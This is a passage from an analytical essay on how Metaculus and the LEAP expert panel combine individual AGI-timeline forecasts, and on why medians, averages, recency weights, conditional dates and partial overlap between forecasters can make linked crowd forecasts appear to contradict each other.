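3. At least k forecasters have dᵢ ≤ t.
4. The median of the dates dᵢ is no later than t.

Statement 1 first holds on the date when the median probability reaches p. Statement 4 first holds on the median of the forecasters' dates. Since the statements are equivalent, these are the same date. The argument does not require p to be 50%, so the result also holds for the date by which AGI is 25% or 90% likely.

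On a graph with dates along the bottom and probability up the side, one can take the median vertically, at each date, or horizontally, at each probability. Both methods give the same crowd curve. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that the two are equivalent "under certain conditions". They worked with quantiles, the values at which a cumulative curve reaches given probabilities, which are dates in an AGI forecast.

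The number of forecasters has to be odd because the median of an even number of answers is the midpoint between the middle two, and midpoints of dates don't have to match midpoints of probabilities. Suppose Ada spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2029 to the start of 2031, and Ben spreads his from the start of 2030 to the start of 2050. Their median dates are 2030 and 2040, so the midpoint is 2035. But the midpoint of their probabilities reaches 50% in late 2030, when Ada is at about 95% and Ben at about 5%. This makes little difference in a crowd of 1,900, where the two middle forecasters usually give nearly the same answer.

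The proof still holds when forecasters have unequal weights, as long as each forecaster has the same weight on both questions, since one can count weight instead of people. It no longer applies if the site gives someone more weight on the date question than on the yes-or-no question.

### An averaged curve beside a median probability

The match also fails if a platform uses a linear pool for dates and a median for yes-or-no questions. In this example, five coherent forecasters give their probabilities that general AI will have arrived by the start of each of two years.

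| | By the start of 2030 | By the start of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5% | 10% |
| Ben | 10% | 20% |
| Cleo | 20% | 45% |
| Dan | 90% | 97% |
| Eva | 95% | 99% |
| Median | 20% | 45% |
| Mean | 44% | 54.2% |

On the yes-or-no question "Will general AI arrive before 2032?", the platform shows the median, 45%. On the date question, it averages the five curves and shows the date when the average reaches 50%. If the average rises in a straight line between the two columns, that date is in early March 2031. The date forecast therefore implies that general AI will probably arrive before 2032, while the yes-or-no forecast implies that it probably won't.

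The median for 2032 is Cleo's answer of 45%, and it would be the same if Dan and Eva had said 50% instead of 97% and 99%. The average reflects their near certainty, which makes the crowd's date earlier. If both questions used medians, the crowd's date would be Cleo's own median date, around the middle of 2032 if her probability kept rising at about the same rate.

Averaging can also make the date later. If the five answers for 2032 had been 1%, 5%, 55%, 60% and 70%, the median would have been 55% and the average 38%. The direction of the shift depends on whether the more extreme forecasters expect AGI early or doubt it.

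The median rule's date must lie between the dates when the averaged curve reaches 25% and 75%, which limits how far apart the two dates can be. On the date when the median probability is 50%, at least half of the forecasters give 50% or more, so the average is at least 25%. At least half also give 50% or less, so the average is at most 75%.

On the June 2026 Metaculus curve for general AI, the 25% point came almost four years before the February 2033 median, and the 75% point came more than eight years after it. If that curve is an average, switching to medians could have moved the headline date that far in either direction without anyone changing their forecast. The real difference is probably much smaller, because shifts that large would require about half the crowd to be completely certain.

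Mixing the two rules can also reverse the order of two milestones, which can't happen when one rule combines all the answers. Suppose the table is about general AI, and the same five people give weakly general AI probabilities of 12%, 25%, 48%, 98% and 99% for arrival by the start of 2032. If the weaker milestone is a yes-or-no question, the platform shows the median, 48%. If general AI is a date question, the platform's averaged curve gives it a 54% chance of arriving by the same day. The stronger milestone then appears more likely, although all five people gave the weaker one at least as high a probability.

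### What Metaculus's documentation confirms

Metaculus uses a median for yes-or-no questions. In its FAQ's example of Alex, Bailey and Cedar, the median is 60%, while the average would be 53%. An Effective Altruism Forum study of the site's yes-or-no questions, *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, also describes the crowd forecast as a median that favors recent answers.

The Metaculus FAQ doesn't state how the site combines individual forecasts on date questions. A site could produce a crowd curve by averaging everyone's probabilities at each date, taking the median of those probabilities at each date, or taking the median of everyone's dates at each probability. The last two methods give the same curve, so it's unclear only whether Metaculus uses averages or medians. The FAQ's general statement that the crowd forecast is "based on the median" suggests medians, but the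 FAQ also mentions "a median or a weighted aggregate" in discussing question groups.

According to an older description of its method, Metaculus combined individual forecasts into a weighted crowd distribution, which sounds more like averaging but would fit either rule. The introduction to the website's published code doesn't explain how the site combines forecasts. It seems likely that Metaculus averages the curves on date questions, but the documentation doesn't confirm this, so a mixture of rules is only a possible explanation for any particular contradiction on the site.

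Even if Metaculus does average, this can't explain the whole 2023 mismatch, because all three questions asked for a date or a length of time and the site presumably combined the answers to each in the same way. But the difference between the medians of two averaged curves still needn't equal the median gap.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

With medians, it makes no difference whether one combines the curves vertically or horizontally. With averages, it makes a large difference. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, write the two methods as follows, here with t for a date and p for a probability:

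vertical: F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

horizontal: d(p) = (d₁(p) + … + dₙ(p)) ÷ n

The vertical method is the linear pool. The horizontal method averages the dates at which each person reaches a given probability, such as 50%. Suppose the median dates for the five forecasters in the table are 2060 for Ada, 2045 for Ben, mid-2032 for Cleo, 2029 for Dan and 2028 for Eva. The horizontal average is then late 2038, while the linear pool gives March 2031 and the median rule gives mid-2032. The same five people therefore have three crowd dates that span almost eight years.

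The two averages also differ in how uncertain they make the crowd look. In an illustration from Yu and colleagues, two forecasters have equally narrow bell curves with different centers. Translated into years, Ada expects AGI around 2030 and Ben around 2035, each with a standard deviation of one year. (The standard deviation measures how far a distribution spreads around its mean. About two thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of the center.) Averaging their dates gives another bell curve, centered on the middle of 2032 and just as narrow as theirs. Averaging their probabilities gives a curve with two peaks and a standard deviation of 2.7 years. The extra width comes from their disagreement:

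variance of the linear pool = average of the individual variances + variance of the individual means

Each individual variance is 1, and each mean is 2.5 years from the center, which adds 2.5², or 6.25. The total variance is 7.25, so the standard deviation is its square root, about 2.7 years.

Averaging Ada's and Ben's dates gives a 68% chance that AGI arrives in the two years centered on mid-2032. The linear pool gives 7%, as do Ada and Ben individually, so the averaged dates produce a confident forecast of something they both consider unlikely. But if they share a theory and differ only because each has misjudged a number, 2032 may be a better guess than 2030 or 2035, and the linear pool will make the crowd look too uncertain.

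In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved that averaging quantiles always gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities, but a lower variance. They then tested both methods on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of economists. Averaging quantiles did better, both when averaging probabilities gave forecasts that were too confident and when it gave forecasts that weren't confident enough.

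Later work has supported this result in some settings. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports a 2017 finding by Busetti that averaging quantiles beats both linear and logarithmic pools when the individual forecasts have large biases. The linear pool, which averages probabilities, also has a theoretical problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) explains that even if every forecaster is well calibrated, the average of their probabilities generally isn't, because it is too spread out. Hora and colleagues found that the median of the probabilities is better calibrated than the average when experts are independent and well calibrated.

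Experts are often miscalibrated, though, usually because they are too confident. Averaging their quantiles preserves this overconfidence, while the linear pool partly corrects it by adding their disagreement to the spread. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) used 49 studies in which experts had given probability distributions to test whether the true values fell where the combined forecasts implied they should. At the usual 5% threshold, the averaged quantiles failed this test in 28 studies, and the equally weighted linear pool failed in only two.

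Yu and colleagues found more mixed results in forecasts of Covid deaths, where either method could be better depending on the part of the curve. They proposed a method that moves gradually between vertical and horizontal averaging, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* proposed averaging along a slanted line between the two. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) cites a 2019 argument that most applications still focus on the older method, the linear pool.

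None of these tests involved a forecast like the date of AGI. Economists forecast inflation repeatedly and learn within a year or two how accurate they were. AGI forecasters have had no such feedback, so there is less reason to trust the width of their individual curves. They also seem to disagree about how AI progress works, not just about a few numbers. Both points favor the linear pool over averaged dates. Averaging dates also has a practical problem, since anyone who gives AGI less than a 50% chance of ever arriving has no median date to include.

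The choice could matter a lot for AGI, because experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. Suppose their probability distributions for the date of AGI all had the same shape and width, and disagreement between experts accounted for half of the linear pool's variance. Averaging their dates would remove that half, so the linear pool's standard deviation would be about 1.4 times that of the distribution produced by averaging dates.

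### Dates that assume AGI will arrive

Even when two published figures use the same rule, one may depend on a condition that the other doesn't. The LEAP panel's AGI date is an example.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey its members every month through 2028. The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers, and also 60 superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). About 1,400 members of the public also take part. Panelists explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute can later check many of the forecasts against what happened.

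The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarizes the results. For the AGI question, panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. Panelists then gave the year in which they expected this to happen, assuming that it does. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

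It is easy to shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree that AGI exists before 2100. To include it, treat the medians as one person's beliefs and multiply:

P(by year t) = P(before 2100) × P(by year t, if before 2100)

| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
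| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| About 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.50 ÷ 0.80). The published conditional probabilities are 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between them reaches 62.5% around 2057. If the curve flattens over those years, as curves for long-tailed forecasts usually do, the date is a little earlier.

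Someone who holds these beliefs would give 2050 as their conditional median and also answer 40% if asked whether the panel will agree by 2050 that AGI exists. The two answers are consistent, but they can look contradictory to a reader who misses the condition. The gap between the conditional and overall medians grows quickly as confidence in AGI falls. With the same conditional dates, the overall median is about 2053 for someone who gives 90% to the first part and 2065 for someone who gives it two thirds. Anyone who gives it less than 50% has no overall median before 2100.

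Another reason 2057 is only approximate is that the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date, and the overall date depends on which probabilities go with which dates. Suppose three panelists each think that AGI, if it comes this century, is equally likely to come in any year from 2030 until some final year.

| | Chance before 2100 | Final year | Median year, if before 2100 | Overall median year |
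|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 60% | 2050 | 2040 | 2047 |
| Ben | 80% | 2090 | 2060 | 2067 |
| Cleo | 95% | 2070 | 2050 | 2051 |

The medians of their two answers are 80% and 2050, the same as the LEAP experts' medians. Calculating each person's overall date and then taking the median gives 2051. Combining the median probability with the median conditional curve, as in the LEAP calculation, gives 2055. The two methods would have agreed if those who doubt AGI had also given the latest dates, which seems more likely in practice. The institute could settle this by calculating an overall date for each panelist before taking the median.

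The condition also affects comparisons between LEAP and Metaculus. Where a Metaculus date question lets forecasters leave probability beyond the last date, its median already reflects their doubts about whether the event will happen. The LEAP date comparable to Metaculus' February 2033 is therefore 2057, which makes the gap about 24 years instead of 17. The two forecasts still define AGI differently. LEAP's event is also a majority of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, which could happen some time after AGI arrives. In the institute's summary, the main text requires an AI system to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote says "the top human performance".

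The Metaculus question at the center of the 2023 case is also conditional, since it asks how long superintelligence will take *after* a weak AGI is created. Unlike people answering the date questions, people answering this one can ignore futures in which weak AGI never arrives. This difference probably explains little of the 31-month shortfall, because the crowd expected weak AGI within about three years and so can't have given much probability to its never arriving.

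### A share of the panel reported as a probability

Two figures can also seem to conflict because readers mistake what one of them measures. This happened with a question from LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025.

The question described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a useful assistant that rarely makes scientific breakthroughs, although it can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The "moderate" scenario lies between them. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

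On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the experts had forecast a share of votes, not a probability. Two experts who expect 30% of the panel to choose a scenario would both answer 30%, even if one is 51% sure of that share and the other is 99% sure.

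The critics also worked out what a careful panelist should answer. Suppose Ada gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The institute scores answers by their squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

23% × 85% + 77% × 10% = 27%

If the institute had scored absolute error instead, her best answer would have been the median share, 10%, even though her belief about AI would have been the same.

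Working backward from a share to a probability requires knowing how reliable each panelist thinks the panel will be. If s is the share they forecast, a the share they expect if progress is rapid and b the share they expect if it isn't, then under squared-error scoring:

probability of rapid progress = (s − b) ÷ (a − b)

With Ada's 85% and 10%, a forecast share of 23% implies a probability of about 17%. The same share implies 7.5% for someone who expected 60% and 20%, and about 28% for someone who expected 70% and 5%. The share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when the panelist expects a unanimous and correct vote. LEAP didn't ask for a and b, so nobody can calculate the experts' probabilities from their answers.

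A separate criticism concerned the choice of scenarios. One critic thought even the slow one was very ambitious for 2030, and since there was no slower option, a vote for "slow" could also mean almost no progress. The institute's researchers replied that panelists had to choose the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower, but they agreed the report should have made this clear.

They first responded to the main criticism by defending their description of the results as probabilities. By early December 2025, they had revised the report and the announcement, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

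The researchers still had reason to ask how the panel would vote. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. One researcher also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. The critics mostly accepted this and noted that the disputed question was only one of 18. One critic suggested asking forecasters directly for the probability of each scenario and then, as a separate question that the institute could score, how the panel would vote.

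The revision corrected the description of the question, but it couldn't change how panelists had understood the question when they answered. At least one superforecaster admitted answering with a probability. Others probably did the same, since the scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages and the institute's own authors had confused probabilities with forecast shares. The 23% may therefore be an average of some panelists' probabilities and others' forecast shares.

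Read as a probability, LEAP's 23% would mean that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance of happening by the end of 2030. That appears to contradict the eighth wave's medians, which imply only about a 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Experts raised their expectations of AI's impact between the two waves, so the passage of time can't explain the difference. But the 23% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, so a minority of very confident experts could have raised the average without affecting the medians. The AGI question also sets a stricter test, since it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, limits the cost and requires a majority of the panel to agree.

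## Recency weighting and outdated forecasts

The proofs that medians and averages keep two milestones in order assume that each forecaster has the same weight on both questions. This isn't the case on Metaculus, where a forecaster's weight on a question depends on how many people have answered it since they last did. Someone who updates their forecast for general AI but leaves an old one for weakly general AI can count heavily on the first question and hardly at all on the second. The two crowd forecasts can then contradict each other even if the same people answered both questions and each person's forecasts were consistent.

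### How Metaculus weights an answer

Metaculus computes the Community Prediction in four steps:

1. Keep each forecaster's standing forecast and drop their earlier answers.
2. Number the answers from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is 1 and the newest is N, the number of forecasters.
3. Give answer n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
4. Combine the weighted answers.

The formula in step 3 comes from an older description of the method. According to that description, about √N forecasters have to answer or update before the crowd forecast changes substantially. The current Metaculus FAQ uses the same numbering and also explains the weights in terms of how many people it takes to change the forecast.

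Metaculus explains step 4 in its analysis of a 2026 tournament between human and AI forecasters. The site takes the median on yes-or-no questions, rescaled medians on multiple-choice questions, and the average of the curves on numeric questions. Date questions use the same kind of curve as numeric ones, so Metaculus presumably averages those too. If so, a date question and a yes-or-no question on the site can disagree because one uses an average and the other a median.

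The FAQ's example of Alex, Bailey and Cedar omits the weights. After Bailey withdraws, Alex's older 80% has a weight of e¹, or 2.7, and Cedar's newer 20% has a weight of e^√2, or 4.1. Cedar's forecast therefore has 60% of the total weight, and a strict weighted median would be 20% instead of the 50% in the example.

### A few dozen people in a crowd of 1,800

The square root makes the weights fall more slowly in a large crowd than in a small one. For someone k places behind the newest forecaster, where k is small compared with N:

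√(N − k) ≈ √N − k ÷ (2√N)

The weight therefore falls by a factor of e every 2√N places, which is about 85 places in a crowd of 1,800. The newest √N people hold about 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of the total weight, and slightly more in crowds of realistic size.

A useful summary is the effective number of forecasters, the number of equally weighted people whose average would be as stable as the weighted one. If forecasts are independent and equally variable, it equals the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights. Integrals approximate both totals well:

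total weight ≈ 2(√N − 1) × e^√N

total of squared weights ≈ (√N − ½) × e^(2√N)

effective number ≈ 4(√N − 1)² ÷ (√N − ½)

The table applies these formulas to crowds of three sizes. The middle size matches the gap question's crowd in the latest 2026 reading, and the largest is about the size of the crowd on the weakly general AI question.

| Forecasters | Newest √N | Their share of the weight | Newest answers holding half the weight | Effective number |
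|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 43% | 12 | 34 |
| 357 | 19 | 42% | 24 | 70 |
| 1,800 | 42 | 40% | 57 | 164 |

In the crowd of 1,800, the newest answer has about 1.2% of the weight, roughly 22 times an equal share. The oldest 900 answers together have about three millionths of the weight. The forecaster count on the question page still includes them, but the crowd forecast would be the same without them.

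If 42 of the 1,800 forecasters on a yes-or-no question updated to probabilities higher than everyone else's, the median would move from the 50th percentile of the other forecasters' answers to the 51st with equal weights, but to about the 83rd with Metaculus' weights. When one of Metaculus' AGI questions had 298 forecasters, almost 18 new predictions arrived in a week, close to the square root of 298, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2039.

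The small effective number also makes the crowd forecast noisier. Suppose people's probabilities that general AI arrives by February 2033 have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 1,800 equally weighted forecasters, the average would typically be off by 0.7 points (30 ÷ √1,800) by chance, depending on who answered. With recency weighting, it would be off by 2.3 (30 ÷ √164). On the June 2026 curve for general AI, 2.3 points corresponds to about four months before the median or nine months after it. The latest mismatch between the gap question and the two dates is only about ten months, so some of it could come from who happened to visit the site last. But the calculation assumes that forecasts are independent, and people who can see the crowd forecast may copy it.

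Recency weighting can also let a small group correct errors more easily than the size of the crowd suggests. One corrected forecast barely changes the aggregate, but if two dozen of a question's 357 forecasters noticed a contradiction and updated together, they would hold half the weight.

### What one forecaster can change

A Metaculus employee measured each forecaster's influence by recomputing the crowd forecast without that person and comparing the two Brier scores. More than 90% of the contributions changed the score by no more than 2%. But even on questions with over 100 forecasters, some people improved or worsened the score by 5% to 10%.

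The average contribution made the crowd more accurate, while the average user made it slightly less accurate. Both can be true because prolific forecasters account for many of the contributions, and most of them helped. Even people who entered exactly the current crowd forecast sometimes changed the score by more than 10%. According to the analyst, this is because such an answer makes the median slower to move when others update. The analyst found the recency-weighted median sometimes jumpy, but thought it worked well and was hard to beat.

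The jumps come from combining steep recency weights with a median. Suppose 100 forecasters fall into two camps, one near 20% and the other near 60%, with almost equal total weight. A new answer has about 5% of the weight, enough to move the median from one camp to the other. An average would move less. If the question asked for a date and the site averaged forecasters' probability curves, the same new answer could change the crowd's probability at the crowd's median date by at most 2.7 points.

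### Two milestones in the wrong order

Unequal weights can make the crowd's forecast date for general AI earlier than its date for weakly general AI, even when no forecaster expects that order. Suppose 100 people answer both questions. Half expect fast progress and half slow, and each person is nearly certain of their dates.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Question updated last |
|---|---|---|---|
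| 50 fast-progress forecasters | 2027 | 2028 | General AI |
| 50 slow-progress forecasters | 2032 | 2040 | Weakly general AI |
| Crowd forecast | 2032 | 2028 | |

The newest 50 answers on each question hold 96% of the weight. The slow-progress forecasters therefore set the date for weakly general AI and the fast-progress forecasters set the date for general AI, so the stronger milestone appears to come four years before the weaker one. A weighted median and an average of the curves would give the same dates, because an averaged curve of near-certain forecasts reaches 50% at the date given by the camp with more weight.

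The order would still reverse if each camp had only 51% of the weight, rather than 96%, on the question it updated last. Reversing it would take a larger imbalance on a site that averaged the dates themselves. Even if the fast-progress camp had no weight on weakly general AI, it would need more than two thirds of the weight on general AI to reverse the order.

Averaging the dates wouldn't guarantee that the gap between them matches a separate forecast of the gap, however. Suppose both camps have equal weight on the two date questions, so that the average dates are mid-2029 and 2034, four and a half years apart. If the fast-progress camp was the last to update its forecasts on a third question about the gap, its one-year answer gets 96% of the weight, and the average gap is only about 1.3 years. This could have caused part of the 2023 mismatch.

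This can happen only if people with different views update different questions. That is plausible, since a breakthrough in robotics might lead enthusiasts to update the general AI question, which includes assembling a model car, without giving them a reason to update the other one. But none of the four Metaculus readings from 2023 to 2026 has the milestones in the wrong order. If different groups did update different questions, the effect was too weak to reverse the dates, although it could still have changed the gap between them.

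### Answers from different years

Outdated answers cause a separate problem, which would remain even if every forecaster had equal weight. Suppose that in January 2022 Ada expects weakly general AI in 2040 and general AI in 2050. A year later, after seeing impressive new systems, she expects them in 2028 and 2034. She updates her answer on general AI but forgets the other question. Her standing forecasts now put weakly general AI in 2040 and general AI in 2034, although she never believed that the stronger system would come first.

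If many people do the same, the published dates will be in the wrong order too. Equal weights would fix the example with the two camps, where each person's pair of dates makes sense, but not Ada's record. Getting a consistent pair from Ada would require using answers she gave at about the same time.

Recency weighting reduces this problem when other people keep answering, because their new answers push Ada's old one down the list. But the weights depend on an answer's place in the order, not its age. If nobody has answered a question for two years, the newest answer still has the largest weight. A busy date question and a quiet gap question can therefore reflect opinions from quite different periods, even though the site applies the same formula to both.

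Forgotten updates, one proposed explanation for the 2023 mismatch, don't fit it very well. The crowd's date for general AI had moved from 2057 to 2031 in about a year. People who expected such slow progress in 2022 presumably also expected a long wait between weak AGI and superintelligence, so their outdated answers should have made the crowd's estimate of that wait too long, but it was too short. Outdated answers to the general AI question would fit better, since late dates there would lengthen the time between the milestones. But that forecast had just moved by 26 years, so it must have depended mainly on recent answers.

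### Reaffirming and automatic withdrawal

Forecasters who still agree with an old forecast can reaffirm it, which resubmits it with a new date. Metaculus added a button for this in February 2023, according to *christian's Quick takes* (2023). Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* explains that reaffirming did not affect a forecaster's own score but should make the crowd forecast more accurate. Forecasters therefore had little personal reason to use the button.

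Forecasters can move a crowd forecast by reaffirming their old predictions, even if none of them has changed their mind. If the 50 slow-progress forecasters in the table reaffirmed their dates for general AI, they would become the newest group on that question, and the crowd date would move from 2028 to 2040. The published graph would look as if the crowd had become much more pessimistic about progress.

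Metaculus now also withdraws old answers automatically. By default, an answer expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it, though forecasters can change this percentage in their settings. The site emails forecasters a reminder first. Those who let an answer expire earn no score on the question until they forecast again, which gives them a reason to keep their answers current.

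An answer stays in the crowd forecast for 36.5 days on a question that lasts one year, and for five years on a question that lasts 50 years. On the longer question, an answer from January 2023 could count until January 2028. The rule therefore works well for short questions but does little to remove outdated answers from AGI questions that stay open for decades, even though AGI forecasts have sometimes moved by decades in a single year.

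The rule can also create new mismatches between linked questions. If one question runs for 20 years and another for 50, the forecasts of someone who answers both on the same day and never returns will count for two years on the first and five on the second. For the last three of those five years, this person counts only on the second question, so the order of the milestones is no longer guaranteed, even with equal weights.

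Metaculus' *News* page lists a notice titled "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal" under June 18, 2025. The word "updates" suggests that some form of the feature already existed or that Metaculus had already announced it. The FAQ doesn't specify whether the rule covers answers from before it began, which matters for questions as old as the AGI ones. A 2021 answer to a 50-year question would expire in 2026 if the five years run from the day of the answer, but in June 2030 if they run from the day of the notice.

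Withdrawing an answer doesn't change past crowd forecasts. The answer still counts for the period when it was active, so the 2023 figures are the same ones readers saw at the time and still include any outdated answers.

### Whether newer answers deserve more weight

Most people don't return to a question every time there is news, so a crowd forecast that weights all answers equally would be slow to reflect it. Newer answers can also draw on more information. If a company announced yesterday that its system had passed one of the tests for general AI, ten answers from today would probably be more informative than a hundred from last year.

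Results on past questions support some recency weighting. Forecasts that gave more weight to recent answers did better than unweighted ones on the roughly 850 resolved yes-or-no questions used to compare medians with means. Weighting by each forecaster's quality did better still. The choice of weights mattered more than the choice between a median and a mean.

The crowd may still react slightly too slowly on large questions. If it does, a rise in the forecast today should make another rise tomorrow more likely. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests this by measuring the correlation between successive changes. On questions with few predictions, a change was more often followed by one in the opposite direction, which suggests noise. On the largest questions, successive changes had a positive correlation of around 0.1.

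A fixed formula can't tell a week with important news from a week in which a few people happened to visit. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, propose weights that depend on when opinion last shifted. Their method works as follows:

1. Assume at first that there is a one in ten chance of an opinion-changing event between any two consecutive answers.
2. Sort the answers into five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. For each past moment, calculate how well the counts fit the idea that the answers before and after it came from two different distributions.
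3. Combine this with the starting assumption, using Bayes' theorem, to get the probability that each moment was the latest shift in opinion.
4. Give each answer a weight equal to the probability that the latest shift had happened by the time of that answer, and take the weighted median.

If there is one obvious shift, answers from before it get almost no weight. If there is none, the weights decrease smoothly from the newest answer to the oldest. In the paper's main example, forecasters estimated the chance that Donald Trump would be president in 2019. Many answers arrived in early August 2017, noticeably higher than earlier ones. Two months later, the method weighted answers from after that burst between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones below 0.25.

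Hassoun and colleagues compared several methods of combining forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions, which averaged 893 forecasts each. They scored the combined forecasts at early, middle and late points in each question's life. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Weights used for the median | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Kairosis | 0.137 |
| Equal weights | 0.143 |
| Only the newest 20% of answers | 0.143 |
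| Exponential decay | 0.151 |

Kairosis's improvement over equal weights is small but fairly consistent. On a measure calculated question by question, it closed about 6% of the distance between the equally weighted median and a perfect forecast, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. It doesn't protect against a crowd that overreacts, and on some questions it followed a shift in opinion toward the wrong answer.

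Exponential decay did worse than equal weights, which suggests that weights can favor recent answers too strongly. But this is weak evidence about Metaculus' own formula, which the study didn't test. In the study's version, each answer had 10% less weight than the next newer one, which caps the effective number of answers at 19 (1.9 ÷ 0.1), however large the crowd. Metaculus' formula would give 114 for a crowd of 893, so it discards much less information. The study also used every answer in the data, whereas Metaculus counts only the latest from each person.

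More accurate weights on each question won't necessarily make linked questions more consistent. Kairosis identifies the latest shift in forecasts on each question separately. If a robotics breakthrough changed forecasts for general AI but not for weakly general AI, the method would give almost no weight to older answers on the first question but keep many of them on the second, so the same person would have very different weights on the two.

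A site could instead give each person one weight for all the linked questions, perhaps based on the last time they answered any of them. This would remove the mismatch in weights, but Ada's forgotten 2040 date would then count as much as her new date for general AI. It would work better if people reviewed all the linked questions together. Metaculus already makes this easy for questions grouped on one page, because reaffirming there renews all of a person's answers in the group at once. However, the AGI date and gap questions are on separate pages.

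## Different forecasters on different questions

Most people skip most questions, and skipping a question has the same effect as having no weight on it. A site can give someone the same weight on every linked question only if that person has answered them all. Two crowd forecasts can therefore contradict each other even when every answer is recent, each forecaster's answers are consistent with one another, and all answers count equally.

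Suppose optimists expect weakly general AI in 2028 and general AI in 2030, while skeptics expect them in 2040 and 2055. Suppose also that most people who answer the question about weakly general AI are skeptics, and most who answer the question about general AI are optimists.

| | Date for weakly general AI | People who gave it | Date for general AI | People who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 2028 | 40 | 2030 | 30 |
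| Skeptics | 2040 | 60 | 2055 | 10 |
| Crowd median | 2040 | 100 | 2030 | 40 |

The crowd puts general AI ten years before weakly general AI, although no individual forecaster does. Averaging the forecasters' probability curves gives the same two dates if each person is nearly certain of their own date. Averaging the dates themselves narrowly keeps weakly general AI first, at about 2035, with general AI at about 2036. That order would not hold if the general AI question had 32 optimists and 8 skeptics.

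All 40 people who answered the general AI question may also have answered the one about weakly general AI. Their median dates are 2028 for weakly general AI and 2030 for general AI, which is the right order. The reversal comes entirely from the other 60 people, 10 optimists and 50 skeptics, who gave a date only for weakly general AI.

The same two camps could produce a mismatch like the one in 2023, when the forecast gap was shorter than the time between the forecast dates. If all 100 people answered both date questions, the median dates would be 2040 and 2055, 15 years apart. If only the 30 optimists and 10 skeptics went on to answer a question about the gap, their median answer would be two years.

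### How much overlap prevents a reversal

If everyone who answered both of two linked questions puts the milestones in the right order, their median dates are in the right order too. Any reversal in the published medians must then come from people who answered only one question. The more of these people there are, the further they can move the published median.

Suppose N people answered a question and K of them belong to the overlap group. At least half of the N people gave a date no later than the published median. At most N − K of these are outsiders, so at least N/2 − (N − K) of them, or K − N/2, belong to the overlap group. As a share of that group, this is:

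(K − N/2) ÷ K = 1 − N/(2K)

If we count backward from the latest date, we find that at least the same share of the overlap group gave a date at or after the published median. The published median therefore lies between the overlap group's percentiles 1 − N/(2K) and N/(2K).

| Share of the question's forecasters in the overlap group | Range for the published median, in percentiles of the overlap group |
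|---|---|
| 95% | 47 to 53 |
| 90% | 44 to 56 |
| 80% | 37.5 to 62.5 |
| 67% | 25 to 75 |
| 60% | 17 to 83 |
| 50% or less | No limit |

If the overlap group makes up 50% or less of a crowd, the other forecasters can move the median past every date in the overlap group. In the opening example, the overlap group is the whole crowd on general AI but only 40% of the crowd on weakly general AI, so its dates don't limit the median for weakly general AI.

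The limits also show when a reversal is impossible. If 80% of the forecasters on each question answered both, the other forecasters can move the published median for weakly general AI no later than the overlap group's 62.5th percentile, and the median for general AI no earlier than the group's 37.5th. So if the overlap group's 37.5th percentile for general AI is later than its 62.5th percentile for weakly general AI, the published medians must be in the right order.

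An averaged curve has the same limits. Let s be the overlap group's share of the crowd, K/N. On the published median date, the two groups' average probabilities must satisfy:

50% = s × (overlap group's probability) + (1 − s) × (outsiders' probability)

The outsiders' probability must be between 0% and 100%. If it is 0%, the overlap group's probability is 1/(2s), and if it is 100%, the group's probability is 1 − 1/(2s). These are the same percentiles as before, so the limits hold for Metaculus dates whether the site averages the curves or takes medians.

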